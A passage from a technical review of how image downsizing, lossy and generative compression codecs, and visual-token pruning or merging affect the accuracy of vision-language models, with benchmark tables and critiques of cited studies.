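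Lin and colleagues could easily settle the matter by enlarging the thumbnails back to 1024 by 1024 pixels and giving those to Qwen, but they report no such test. Checking the number of tokens that OpenAI billed could also show whether the script had sent the original files.

### Why more pixels do not always help

A model can also fail on images that are larger than it needs. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) enlarged images by 1.5 to 6 times with bicubic interpolation, which fills in new pixels from their neighbours, or placed them unchanged on a larger white canvas. Neither step removes anything from the image, so an ideal model would give the same answers. They tested ten models on 1,000 questions and identified three ways answers go wrong.

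- **Downsizing loss.** The larger image exceeds the model's token limit, and the software shrinks it again, discarding detail.
- **Tokenization artefacts.** The patch boundaries cut through objects in new places, or each patch contains an unusual amount of detail.
- **Attention dilution.** The number of tokens grows, and the language model's attention spreads over patches that have nothing to do with the question.

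The evidence for the third is weaker. Adding white space in only one direction creates fewer tokens than adding it in both, but it lowered accuracy by 5–18%, while adding it in both lowered accuracy by at most 10%. Schild and de Melo conclude that long, thin images disrupt the codes that mark each patch's position, and that this reduces accuracy more than the extra tokens do.

Their two metrics track individual questions. The Area Under the Scaling Curve (AUSC) is the share of questions a model got right at the original size that it still gets right, averaged over all the altered versions. The Prediction Variance Score (PVS) is the share of questions it originally got wrong that it gets right after an alteration. For enlarged images, AUSC ranged from 0.68 for Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.89 for Pixtral-12B, and PVS ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. AUSC avoids a weakness of ACE, in which new right answers can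 offset new wrong ones. Qwen2-VL-2B is steadier than Qwen3-VL-8B by ACE but less steady by AUSC.

Schild and de Melo read the high PVS values as a sign that many errors come from how the model divides the image, not from a lack of ability. Guessing could produce much of the same pattern. If a model knew 40% of the answers, guessed among four options on the rest, and guessed again whenever the image changed, its AUSC would be 0.80 and its PVS 0.25, even if image size had no effect on what it knew. Three of the five benchmarks include yes-or-no questions or questions with only a few options, where a new guess often turns a wrong answer into a right one.

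Retraining a model for a larger input removes some of these problems. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models*, first raised the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 336 to 448 pixels per side without training, by stretching its table of patch positions. Accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photos, fell from 58.25% to 56.61%. After light training at the new size, it rose to 60.25%. The gain came from the higher resolution, since the same training at 336 pixels gave only 58.19%.

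Increasing the resolution further eventually stopped helping, even with training. The TextVQA score fell from 58.86% at 560 pixels to 56.98% at 672. Across eight benchmarks, the best size was always 336, 448 or 560 pixels, never the smallest or the largest. Luo and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant tokens and poor adaptation. Poor adaptation alone seems enough to explain it, since a 672-pixel input has four times as many patches as LLaVA was built for, and a short round of training may not have prepared the model for them.

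They also propose a formula for choosing the size for a task T without training a model at every size:

size(T) = 336 × (1 + k · C(T) · V(T)).

C(T) is the average visual complexity of the images, V(T) is the relative change in the model's uncertainty when its input grows, and k is a constant, set to 34 using three of the benchmarks. For TextVQA, C · V is 0.0142, which gives 498 pixels, or 448 after rounding down to an available size. The formula picks the best size for all eight benchmarks, but this is modest support because there were only three sizes to choose from and the test used one model. For one benchmark, a set of science questions, the formula gives 442 pixels, and a result 6 pixels higher would have led to the wrong size.

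Newer models also work best at particular image sizes. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), a study of how models perceive typography, GPT-5.2 did best on images at their original size. Its score fell by 4.4 points when the images were doubled in size and by over 12 when each side was cut to a quarter of its length. It recognised colours well at every scale, as the sampling limit would predict. Its ability to judge font size fell to chance at both extremes, even though doubling the images removed no detail. Rescaling changes the size of the letters in pixels, so the correct font size may have changed too. *MindVL* (2025) also found an intermediate size best for reading text. Enlarging very small images helped, because the training data had not included such sizes, but enlarging them further blurred them and lowered the score.

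### Telling lost detail from poor handling

The two causes need different remedies. If lowering the resolution has removed the detail, only a larger budget helps. If the model handles the image's size badly, enlarging the small image or retraining the model may be enough, without a larger budget.

Res-Bench (Li and colleagues) comes closest to separating the effect of lost detail from the effect of smaller image size. Qwen2.5-VL scored 59.8% on images of 896 pixels and 53.2% on the same images at 448 pixels, a loss of 6.6 points. Padding the small images back to 896 pixels with blank space raised the score to 55.3%, and enlarging them with a super-resolution model, which invents plausible fine detail, raised it to 55.8%. About a third of the loss was therefore recovered without any new information about the scene. At 224 pixels the loss was 15.3 points and super-resolution recovered only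 3.3 of them, so lost detail probably caused a larger share of the drop at that size. Super-resolution can add only what its training makes likely, so it might put a sharp but wrong digit on a blurred invoice, although Li and colleagues describe it as restoring information.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the answers it gave from full-size table images over those it gave from shrunken ones. The input images during training were all full-size. On WikiTableQuestions, with images shrunk to 10% of their original width and height, the model's accuracy rose from 40.0% to 51.0%, while at full size it rose by only 3.5 points. The shrunken tables were the same before and after training, so either the untrained model had left some of their detail unused or the trained one had become better at guessing.

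Vohra and Xu found that Claude had trouble recognising small objects in large photos even at full size. They asked 601 questions about such objects, sending each photo both whole and as an overview with up to nine tiles. For the 304 questions where Claude received the whole photo at full size, the tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Where the service shrank the photo, the tiles added about 17 points for both. Small objects seem easier to recognise when they fill more of an image, whether or not the photo has been shrunk.

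Assistants do not always warn users when a detail is missing. On questions that a model answered correctly from tiles but not from the whole photo, Claude and Gemini each replied about half the time that they could not tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in another 43–48% of cases, compared with 5–9% for Claude.

### Different sizes for different questions

If all images are processed at the same resolution, it has to be high enough for the hardest question. Some systems instead look for the lowest resolution that is sufficient for each image and question. *CARES* (2025) runs a model on each training example at several resolutions and labels the example with the lowest one at which the answer is close enough to the correct text. *Resolution as a First-Class Decision* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels 500,000 examples in a similar way, using GPT-5.1 to judge whether the answer still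 means the same as at full resolution. It then trains a small network to predict the resolution from the image and the question. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut computation by 41%, while average accuracy over twelve benchmarks fell from 73.4% to 72.8%. Accuracy fell more on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level exam questions, from 57.4% to 54.0%.

These labels can be misleading because a question is labeled with a small size if the model can answer it without the image or happens to guess correctly at that size. The network then learns that such questions need only a small image. A safer design starts with a small image and lets the model ask for more detail. *Look Where It Matters* (Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a low-resolution overview and let it request sharp crops. The model matched full-resolution accuracy on six benchmarks with 36% of the visual tokens.

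### Drawing the curve

An evaluator can measure the accuracy–resolution curve for a particular job as follows.

1. Collect sharp originals from that job, with questions the model mostly answers correctly at full size. Note the height in pixels of the smallest detail each answer depends on.
2. Shrink every image in equal ratios, for example halving the number of pixels each time. Use a filter that averages, and save the results without lossy compression, which would add a second kind of damage.
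3. Log the number of visual tokens for every call and compare it with the model's rule, to find out what size the model really received.
4. Run the same questions with no image and calculate corrected retention at each size.
5. Enlarge each shrunken image back to its original dimensions and run the questions again. If accuracy recovers, the model was handling the small size badly.
6. Compare answers question by question, and plot each type of question separately against pixels per side and against the height of the detail.

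A curve of score against image resolution can mislead when images are resized or rejected before the model processes them. LLaVA-1.5 stretches thumbnails back to its fixed input size, so its curve shows only the effect of blur. Claude shrinks images wider than 2576 pixels, so a flat curve above that width shows only that the model kept receiving the same size. Rejected images can even make a curve fall as resolution rises. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7% on Vohra and Xu's whole photos because OpenAI's default setting refused 215 of the 601. It scored 79.0% on the photos that were accepted.

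Isolating the effect of resolution requires shrinking the same image, because images with different native sizes can also differ in content. In *OIG-Bench* (2025), a test on illustrated guides, Qwen2.5-VL-72B described the largest images less completely than the smallest, but the largest images probably contain more to describe.

A percentage of the resolution can refer to the side lengths or to the number of pixels. Huang and colleagues use 10% to mean a tenth of each side, which leaves 1% of the pixels. Xia and colleagues use it to mean a tenth of the pixels, which leaves an image 32% as wide as the original. On HiTab, accuracy falls by half at the first resolution and by a few points at the second.

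## Lowering the bit rate

Shrinking an image removes fine detail everywhere, including from the line of text a question may be about. A codec can instead discard more detail in some places than in others, so an assistant's accuracy at a given bit rate depends heavily on the codec.

### How codecs spend bits

Most lossy codecs work in three steps. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) describes them for both JPEG and its neural successors. First, a transform rewrites the pixels as numbers that are easier to compress. Quantisation then rounds those numbers, and this is the step that discards information by design. Finally, entropy coding stores common values as short codes and rare values as longer ones.

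JPEG cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average, and the others give the strength of striped patterns, from broad to fine. JPEG divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 70 becomes 4, which the decoder turns into 64. With a step of 160, the same coefficient becomes 0 and the pattern disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so more coefficients become zero, and long runs of zeros take few bits. The rounding can also erase an attacker's faint changes, so researchers have tried JPEG as a defence against adversarial images.

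A JPEG file has a minimum size at any given resolution. With the standard code tables, even a uniform 8 by 8 block needs 6 bits for its brightness. Adding colour at half resolution brings the total to 32 bits for every 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.125 bits per pixel before the file header. An ordinary JPEG therefore can't reach 0.1 bits per pixel unless software reduces the image's resolution first.

Learned codecs replace JPEG's fixed transform with a neural network. A second network predicts the probability p of each rounded value, and storing the value takes about −log₂ p bits: 1 bit if p is a half, but 10 bits if p is one in a thousand. Training minimises

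R + λD,

where R is the file size, D is the difference between the decoded image and the original, and λ sets the balance between them. If D is the mean squared error, low bit rates produce blur. Suppose the file no longer determines whether a pixel was black (0) or white (1). Decoding it as grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, whereas guessing gives an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5.

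Generative codecs fill in missing detail by guessing, because a sharp guess looks better than grey. Their decoders are image generators, usually generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. *PICD* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal decoder as one that samples a picture from p(X|Y), the distribution of originals X that could have produced the file Y. The decoded pictures then have the same overall statistics as real ones, but any single picture may show things that were not in the original.

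### Eleven codecs and nine models

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers all three families:

- **Traditional:** JPEG, HM and VTM. The last two are the reference software for the video standards HEVC and VVC, which can also compress still images.
- **Learned:** ELIC, TCM and MLICpp.
- **Generative:** HiFiC and MS-ILLM, which use GANs, and DiffEIC, RDEIC and StableCodec, which use diffusion models.

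They compressed 31,273 images with each codec at four bit rates, producing nearly 1.4 million images. They tested nine open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL3 and Janus-Pro families. The seven tasks were POPE, GQA, OCRBench, MMBench, SEED-Bench, captioning everyday photos, and MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about perception.

The models struggled below about 0.1 bpp, but that limit is a rough average, as the results for Qwen-Chat-7B show. With RDEIC, its POPE score fell only from 84.6 at 0.12 bpp to 81.9 at 0.03 bpp. With ELIC, its OCRBench score, out of 1,000, had already fallen from 467 at 0.28 bpp to 336 at 0.12 bpp. A budget of 0.1 bpp may therefore be more than enough for questions about objects but too little for reading text.

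The main tables in the benchmark summarise each codec with a BD-metric, short for Bjøntegaard delta. The method draws a curve through a codec's scores at its four bit rates and averages the vertical distance to a reference, which here is the model's score on uncompressed images. A value of −5 means that compression cost 5 points on average over the range. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B include:

| Codec | Type | OCRBench (of 1,000) | GQA (of 100) |
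|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | traditional | −334.6 | −13.28 |
| ELIC | learned | −86.5 | −4.98 |
| RDEIC | generative | −399.6 | −3.21 |
| StableCodec | generative | −662.1 | −4.77 |

StableCodec did slightly better than ELIC on GQA but lost almost eight times as much on OCRBench. GPT-4o was tested only on OCRBench, where the codecs ranked in the same order. It lost 83 points with ELIC, 277 with JPEG and 557 with StableCodec.

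These averages don't compare the codecs at equal file sizes. On OCRBench, the JPEG files took 0.53 to 0.62 bpp, the ELIC files 0.12 to 0.28 and the RDEIC files 0.03 to 0.11. ELIC clearly beats JPEG, since it lost about a quarter as much with at most about half the bits. But RDEIC's large loss comes partly from its much smaller files, as Qwen-Chat-7B's scores at individual bit rates show:

| Codec | bpp | OCRBench total | Recognising words | Extracting document fields |
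|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.62 | 311 | 68 | 54 |
| ELIC | 0.28 | 467 | 167 | 70 |
| ELIC | 0.12 | 336 | 138 | 43 |
| RDEIC | 0.11 | 327 | 151 | 24 |
| RDEIC | 0.08 | 310 | 138 | 25 |
| RDEIC | 0.03 | 166 | 80 | 7 |

At nearly equal file sizes, ELIC and RDEIC differ by only 9 points. RDEIC did better than ELIC at recognising words and worse at extracting fields from documents such as receipts. It matched JPEG's total score with about an eighth of the bits. So generative codecs are not always the worst choice for text, although the other diffusion codecs, DiffEIC and StableCodec, did much worse than RDEIC.

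No single measure of image quality predicts all of these scores. OCRBench scores correlated best with PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel accuracy. For GQA and several other general tests, the best predictor was DISTS or FID, which measure how well textures and overall statistics match. A codec that scores well on one of these measures can therefore be a poor choice for a particular job.

Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points to compression. When images were compressed with ELIC, the InternVL3 models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters lost 111, 116 and 117 points on OCRBench, and 4.0, 2.5 and 2.8 on POPE. A larger model that starts from a higher score could still lose a smaller share of it. Models that scored higher on uncompressed images also generally scored higher on compressed ones, so a larger model may be more accurate at a low bit rate without being less sensitive to compression.

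### Lost information and unfamiliar images

Part of the loss occurs because the models have rarely seen such images. Zhang and colleagues separate this from the loss of information by asking how well the model could do if it were trained for compressed images. If L(X, θ) is the score of a model with parameters θ on the originals X, X̂ the compressed images and θ* the best possible parameters for them, then

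L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ) = [L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ*)] + [L(X̂, θ*) − L(X̂, θ)].

The first bracket is the information gap, which no training can close, and the second is the generalisation gap, which training on compressed images could.

They estimated the two gaps by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder separately for three codecs. On POPE, the model scored 86.2 on the original images and 49.9 on JPEG images, which rose to 79.4 after fine-tuning. Unfamiliarity therefore accounted for at least 29.5 of the 36.3 points lost. On SEED-Bench, fine-tuning recovered only 3.8 of the 13.3 points lost to JPEG and only 2.4 of the 17.7 lost to MS-ILLM.

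Nobody knows the best possible parameters, so the generalisation gap is at least as large as the recovered part, and the information gap is no larger than the remainder. Fine-tuning may also teach the model to guess better from a blurred image, which would make the split less clean than it is in the equation.

Their adaptor handles several codecs and bit rates with a single retrained vision encoder. During training, the original encoder processes the uncompressed photo while the new one processes a compressed copy, and the training minimises the difference between their features. The new encoder also receives a code for the codec and compression level. The training data were over 110,000 photos compressed with JPEG, ELIC and MS-ILLM. Zhang and colleagues put the improvement at 10–30%. That describes the larger gains, such as about 30% for JPEG at low bit rates. Averaged over bit rates, the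 gains vary much more. Comparing them with the original losses of Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives the share that the adaptor recovered:

| Codec | Task | Points lost | Points recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | GQA | 14.3 | 11.6 | 82% |
| ELIC | GQA | 4.1 | 3.9 | 96% |
| StableCodec | GQA | 3.9 | 1.3 | 35% |
| JPEG | OCRBench | 339 | 52.5 | 15% |
| ELIC | OCRBench | 98.9 | 10.5 | 11% |
| StableCodec | OCRBench | 625 | 1.3 | 0.2% |

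The apparent minimum bit rate therefore depends on the model and codec as well as the job. If an evaluator allowed a loss of 5 points on GQA, JPEG at these bit rates would fail with the original 3B model and pass with the adapted one, even though the files are identical. The minimum for text looks much harder to lower, but this is uncertain because the adaptor was trained on everyday photos cropped to 336 by 336 pixels, which contain little small print. Training on compressed documents might recover more of the loss.

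The adaptor also helped with codecs outside its training set. It raised POPE scores by about 3 points for HM and MLICpp and 2 for DiffEIC, though DiffEIC's scores on GQA and SEED-Bench fell slightly. With JPEG, it raised the POPE score by 12.6 points when given the codec and level codes, and by 11.9 without them. This matters because an assistant often doesn't know how an uploaded image was compressed.

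### Compression that models do not notice

Compressing an image slightly more each time until a model detects a difference gives a conservative estimate of how few bits the model needs. In psychology, a just noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can perceive. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured this threshold for 20 models. They showed each model an original image and a JPEG copy and asked whether it could see a difference. The threshold was the first compression level at which the model answered yes, gave a consistent explanation and still detected the difference at the next levels.

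They then compressed MME images to each of five models' own average threshold and counted how many answers changed. Averaged over 14 kinds of question, the results were:

| Model | JPEG quality at the threshold | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55 | 11% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 16 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 14% |

A model can fail to notice damage that changes its answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported no difference until the quality setting was almost at its minimum, yet at that setting it changed its answers to about a third of the questions about celebrities. Asking an assistant whether an image is good enough is therefore an unreliable way to set a budget. People noticed JPEG damage at a quality of about 48, but they were watching for flicker between two images, a different task from the models'.

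It is more useful to test directly whether compression changes a model's answers. When Chen and colleagues compressed the images to quality 60, only one model, InternVL2.5-78B, changed any answers, with 2.7% changing for artworks and 5.3% for celebrities. At quality 55, it had changed 13% and 15%, and such a large difference over five quality steps suggests that chance variation played a part. Quality 60 seems nearly harmless on these questions, but it is a mild setting compared with the quality of 1 to 6 that Zhang and colleagues used. On a set of simple black-and-white text images, JPEG at quality 60 even made the files larger.

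### Codecs built for vision-language models

Codecs designed for human viewers preserve details that a model doesn't need. Older codecs for machine vision discard more, but *Token Communication for Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) points out that each one must be trained for a single task, which doesn't suit models that answer any question about any image.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion*, built a codec called CoTAM for multimodal language models. They first compared the features that a vision encoder computes from original and compressed images, layer by layer. The similarity fell slowly in the early layers, dropped sharply where the encoder starts to combine local details into objects and scenes, and partly recovered near the end. They use this pattern to explain why compression hurt counting more than reading large print or describing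 a scene. In their explanation, an encoder counting strawberries has to both recognise them and keep their edges apart.

CoTAM changes both ends of an existing learned codec. Before compression, it averages the attention in the first three layers of CLIP to find the regions likely to matter. A coarse map then assigns each region fewer bits than usual, the usual number, or more. The map takes only 128 bits for an image of 336 by 336 pixels. After decoding, a small network reads the compressed data again and adds features to those that the vision encoder computes from the decoded image. Training keeps the encoder's earliest and final features close to those of the original image.

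CoTAM, built on the learned codec ELIC and tested with LLaVA-1.5-7B, needed 35.99% fewer bits than ELIC for the same scores, averaged over six benchmarks. When built on DCAE, another learned codec, it saved 31.05%. Encoding took only 3–4% longer.

Some of the 36% saving probably comes from the added network, which adapts the model to compressed images much as Zhang and colleagues' adaptor does, so the figure does not mean that 36% of ELIC's bits were useless to the model. When Liu and colleagues removed that network, scores collapsed, while removing the attention map had a smaller effect. Using another codec, Zhang and colleagues found that tuning the codec for the model raised the average POPE score by 0.18 points, adapting the model raised it by 2.43, and doing both raised it by 3.02.

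CoTAM allocates bits without knowing the question. Azizian and Bajić (2026), in *Prompt-Guided Prefiltering for VLM Image Compression*, instead blur the parts of an image that the question doesn't concern. A small version of CLIP gives each region a relevance score s, where 1 is average, and the software blurs the region with a Gaussian filter of width

σ = 0.2 × (3/0.2)^(1−s).

Blurring image regions that matter less to the question lowers the bit rate, because smooth regions take fewer bits in any codec. An irrelevant region (s = 0) gets a blur of σ = 3 pixels, an average one gets 0.2, and a highly relevant one gets almost none. Across two models and three benchmarks, this saved about 28% of the bits with JPEG and 42–47% with HEVC, VVC and a learned codec, at equal accuracy. The model and the decoder need no changes. But the device must know the question before it sends the image, so a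 follow-up question about the background may require a new upload.

A device can also run the vision encoder itself and send compressed visual tokens instead of a picture. *Compressing AI Traffic (2026)* tested this on Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos. Accuracy was 74% with uncompressed tokens, 76% with 94% fewer bits and 72% with 96% fewer, but fell sharply under stronger compression. The model could therefore answer these questions about as well with less than one bit, on average, for each 16-bit number in the tokens. With the visual information removed, accuracy was 21%, although only 55% of the answers were valid.

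### Sharp pictures with wrong text

Blur lets the user, and sometimes the model, see that a detail is unreliable. A generative codec can replace the blur with details that are sharp but wrong. When Hofer and Böhme compressed a photo with HiFiC, the number 2264-7668 came out as a sharp, legible 2264-7664. Google's text recognition software also read the wrong number. In a JPEG of the same size, the digits were hard to read and visibly damaged. Both files used 0.46 bpp, several times the rate at which Zhang and colleagues saw models struggle, so such errors are not confined to extreme compression.

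Hofer and Böhme call a change of meaning caused by compression a miscompression. They inspected 552 images by eye and found examples with all five neural codecs they tried. In one, a traffic light's green arrow became a round green light, which would permit a driver to go in any direction. In another, a car's lit brake lights appeared unlit. They did not measure how often this happens. One diffusion codec, CDC, more often destroyed text visibly, which they consider less risky because people are unlikely to trust the result.

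Similar errors occurred before neural codecs. In 2013, researcher David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox scanners altered numbers even with text recognition switched off. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, a room's measurement on a building plan changed from 21.11 to 14.13 metres. Xerox attributed such errors to JBIG2, a compression standard that can save space by matching similar patterns on a page. The company said the errors could occur with small fonts or repeatedly scanned documents, especially at the strongest compression setting.

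The problem comes from the objective of a generative codec. Xu and colleagues give the example of a codec that decodes an "a" as a "c". The result still meets the codec's standard for visual quality as long as the "c" is clear and fits the picture. *SDGIC (2025)* reports distorted characters and changed meanings with three more generative codecs: VQIR, PICS and PerCo.

Newer codecs can make the fault harder to see. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that existing generative codecs produce malformed objects below their normal bit rates. The paper's own codec, RAE-CoD, still produces natural, recognisable pictures when it compresses a 256 by 256 pixel image to 16 bits. But 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 images, so the decoder has to invent nearly everything. As the bit rate fell, a vision-language model acting as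 judge gave the pictures almost constant ratings for recognisability and quality, while their agreement with the originals declined steadily. An assistant that receives only the decoded picture cannot measure that agreement.

PICD, a codec from Xu and colleagues, avoids part of the problem by sending text separately. It reads the text in a screenshot, compresses the characters without loss, compresses the image, and then uses a diffusion model to combine the two. The text adds few bits. At three bits per character, 2,000 characters take 6,000 bits, or 0.006 bpp for a one-megapixel screenshot. On one set of screenshots, at 0.005 to 0.05 bpp, PICD scored 0.107 higher than MLIC, a learned codec, on text overlap with the original, while PerCo scored 0.057 lower than MLIC. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the full version of PICD reached only 0.46 in a separate test of its components. PICD also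 depends on reading the original correctly, because it stores a misread digit exactly and renders it sharply. An assistant that only needs the text could use the characters directly, without the rendered picture.

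## Cutting the number of visual tokens

Compressing the image file doesn't change the number of visual tokens, so engineers who want to reduce the model's computation have to shorten the token sequence. They can prune tokens, merge or pool several into one, or train the system to summarise the image in a few tokens (learned compression).

### Pruning

Most pruning methods rank tokens by attention. In an attention layer, each token j gives every token i a weight A(j, i), which sets how much of token i's content flows into token j. The weights from one token add up to 1. Each layer calculates several sets of weights in parallel, in units called heads. CLIP and similar encoders also have an extra token, CLS, that collects a summary of the whole image. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Saliency and Coverage*, score each visual token by the attention it receives from CLS, averaged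 over the H heads:

s(i) = (1/H) · Σₕ Aₕ(CLS, i).

With 576 tokens, the average score is about 1/576. The scores don't depend on what the user asks. The software keeps the highest-scoring tokens that fit the budget and deletes the rest before the language model starts. *VisionZip* (2024) also keeps the top-scoring tokens, but merges the others by similarity into a few extra tokens.

FastV, the method introduced in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), prunes inside the language model. In captioning tests on models such as LLaVA-1.5, visual tokens received half as much attention as the system prompt in the first two layers, but only 0.21% as much after that. FastV therefore passes all the tokens through the early layers, ranks the visual ones by attention and discards the lowest. At this stage the score can depend on the question. Gao, Wei and Chen (2026), in *ETC*, give a version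 that averages over the M text tokens as well as the heads:

S(i) = (1/(H · M)) · Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(j, i),

where j runs over the text tokens.

Selecting only the highest-scoring tokens can work badly, because they may all come from one object. Lee and colleagues varied the split between high-scoring tokens and tokens chosen for diversity. More diversity worked better on POPE, where the relevant object can be anywhere in the photo, while more high scorers worked better on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They choose diverse tokens by maximising the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two tokens with cosine similarity c, this determinant is 1 − c², so it is close to zero for near-duplicates. Their method sets the split separately for each image. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it kept 97.5% of full accuracy with 88% less computation, though the time to process the prompt fell by only 22%.

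The ranking also matters less when tokens are removed in later layers. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) found that no tested method beat random deletion in the deep layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from layer 21 onward on MME and layer 24 onward on TextVQA. By then the text tokens probably already contain most of the relevant information from the image. An attacker can also try to manipulate the ranking scores so that the software discards the wrong tokens.

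### Merging and learned compression

Merging averages tokens that resemble each other. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the approach to Token Merging (ToMe). ToMe divides the tokens into two groups, links each token in one group to its closest match in the other, and averages the most similar pairs. It repeats this between the layers of the vision encoder. Averaging two patches of blue sky loses little information, but averaging two different digits may produce a token that matches neither. Pooling, which Gemma 3 uses, is simpler. It averages fixed blocks of neighbouring tokens without checking whether they are alike.

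Learned compression trains part of the system to produce the short sequence. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selection*, present a compressor called Braco, which works between the vision encoder and the projection network:

1. It applies a cosine transform to LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid of tokens, much as JPEG does to a block of pixels.
2. It keeps only the C by C coefficients for the broadest patterns.
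3. It adds a code to each coefficient that marks its place in the transform. If there are at least 16 coefficients, it converts them back into a coarse grid.
4. It adds a few tokens that are weighted averages of the original ones. A small trained network sets the weights, most of them to zero, so that these tokens can capture local details.

Braco combines a fixed reduction, the transform, with a content-based one, the weighted averages. At a budget of 25 tokens, 16 come from the transform and 9 from the weighted averages. At a budget of 4 tokens, the transform supplies one, which is a scaled average of the whole grid, and the weighted averages supply the other three.

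ETC compresses inside the language model. Gao and colleagues place between one and four trainable tokens after the visual tokens and before the text. An attention mask lets these tokens draw on the image but stops the text from doing so directly. Everything the answer takes from the image has to pass through them. If V is the full set of visual tokens, Z the compressed ones, T the question and Y the answer, the unavoidable loss is

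I(Y; V | T) − I(Y; Z | T),

the information about the answer that V contains and Z lacks. This can't be calculated directly, so training instead rewards Z for allowing a small network to reconstruct the visual features, with more weight on those that the question attends to.

After the language model has processed the prompt, ETC deletes the original visual tokens from the model's cache, which stores results that the model reuses while generating text. This saves a lot of memory, but the model still has to process every visual token once.

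| Method | Type | Where it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | fixed reduction | before the vision encoder |
| ToMe | merging | between the encoder's layers |
| VisionZip | pruning and merging | at the encoder's output |
| Braco | learned | between the encoder and the projection network |
| FastV | pruning | after early layers of the language model |
| ETC | learned | in the language model's cache, after it has read the prompt |

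### Shrinking the image often works better than choosing tokens

Liao and colleagues compared plain downsampling with four elaborate methods on Qwen2-VL-7B: FastV; VisionZip and PruMerge+, which both select and merge tokens; and DART, which removes tokens that duplicate others. On eight benchmarks, they removed 75% to 99% of the tokens, which for downsampling meant dividing the image's height and width by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Their evaluation framework, VTC-Bench, is unrelated to VTCBench, which is for rendered text.

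Downsampling gave these scores:

| Benchmark | All tokens | 75% cut | 88.9% cut | 93.75% cut | 96% cut | 99% cut | Retention at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.4 | 86.2 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 82% |
| GQA | 62.3 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 50.1 | 43.5 | 70% |
| MME (points) | 2306 | 2259 | 2127 | 1994 | 1938 | 1589 | 69% |
| MMBench, Chinese | 78.0 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 51.9 | 67% |
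| MMBench, English | 78.9 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 62.0 | 51.6 | 65% |
| MMStar | 57.1 | 50.1 | 44.0 | 40.9 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 59% |
| OCRBench | 80.7 | 64.9 | 48.8 | 40.3 | 32.3 | 13.2 | 16% |
| ChartQA | 81.6 | 65.0 | 24.8 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 15% |

On the six general benchmarks, downsampling beat all four rivals in 26 of 30 comparisons. The exceptions were GQA at the mildest cut and POPE at the three mildest. The scores at 93.75% show the pattern:

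| Method | GQA | MMBench | POPE | MMStar | OCRBench | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 52.6 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 40.9 | 40.3 | 12.7 |
| FastV | 49.0 | 57.1 | 74.9 | 37.5 | 18.7 | 20.6 |
| VisionZip | 49.0 | 54.8 | 80.2 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 28.0 |
| PruMerge+ | 48.7 | 48.4 | 79.2 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 30.0 |
| DART | 49.2 | 53.4 | 78.1 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 19.2 |

On MMBench, downsampling scores 16% higher in relative terms than FastV, the next-best method. In the paper's text, DART is described as the next-best method and the lead is given as 24%, but the paper's table shows FastV scoring higher than DART.

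Liao and colleagues attribute downsampling's success to the benchmarks, in which many questions need only a rough view of the whole scene. The form of the input probably helps too, since Qwen2-VL was trained on whole images of many sizes, not on scattered tokens from a large image. Comparing the methods at equal token counts also understates downsampling's advantage, because a smaller image reduces computation in the vision encoder, while the four other methods remove tokens only after the encoder has done all or most of its work.

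The result reverses on charts because the answer often depends on small labels. Downsampling's ChartQA score fell from 65.0 when each side of the image was halved to 24.8 when each side was cut to a third. Labels 10 to 15 pixels tall would explain this drop if a letter needs about five rows of pixels. VisionZip, whose encoder processed the labels at full size, still scored 48.4 with the same number of tokens as the one-third-size image. When 75% of the tokens were cut, only VisionZip beat downsampling, but all four rival methods did at the three middle cuts. At 99%, every method scored between 11.8 and 13.9, too low for the order to mean much.

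Liao and colleagues' explanation is that the elaborate methods can selectively keep regions with text and numbers. This fits the ChartQA results but not those on OCRBench, where downsampling beat all four rivals until the cut reached 99%. Many OCRBench images are close crops of a word or line, which may account for the difference. The letters are large enough to stay legible after some shrinking, and nearly every token contains part of the text, so few can be discarded safely. DART also did much better on OCRBench than the three methods that rely on attention, which suggests that attention scores often rank text too low.

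### How much the raw scores flatter

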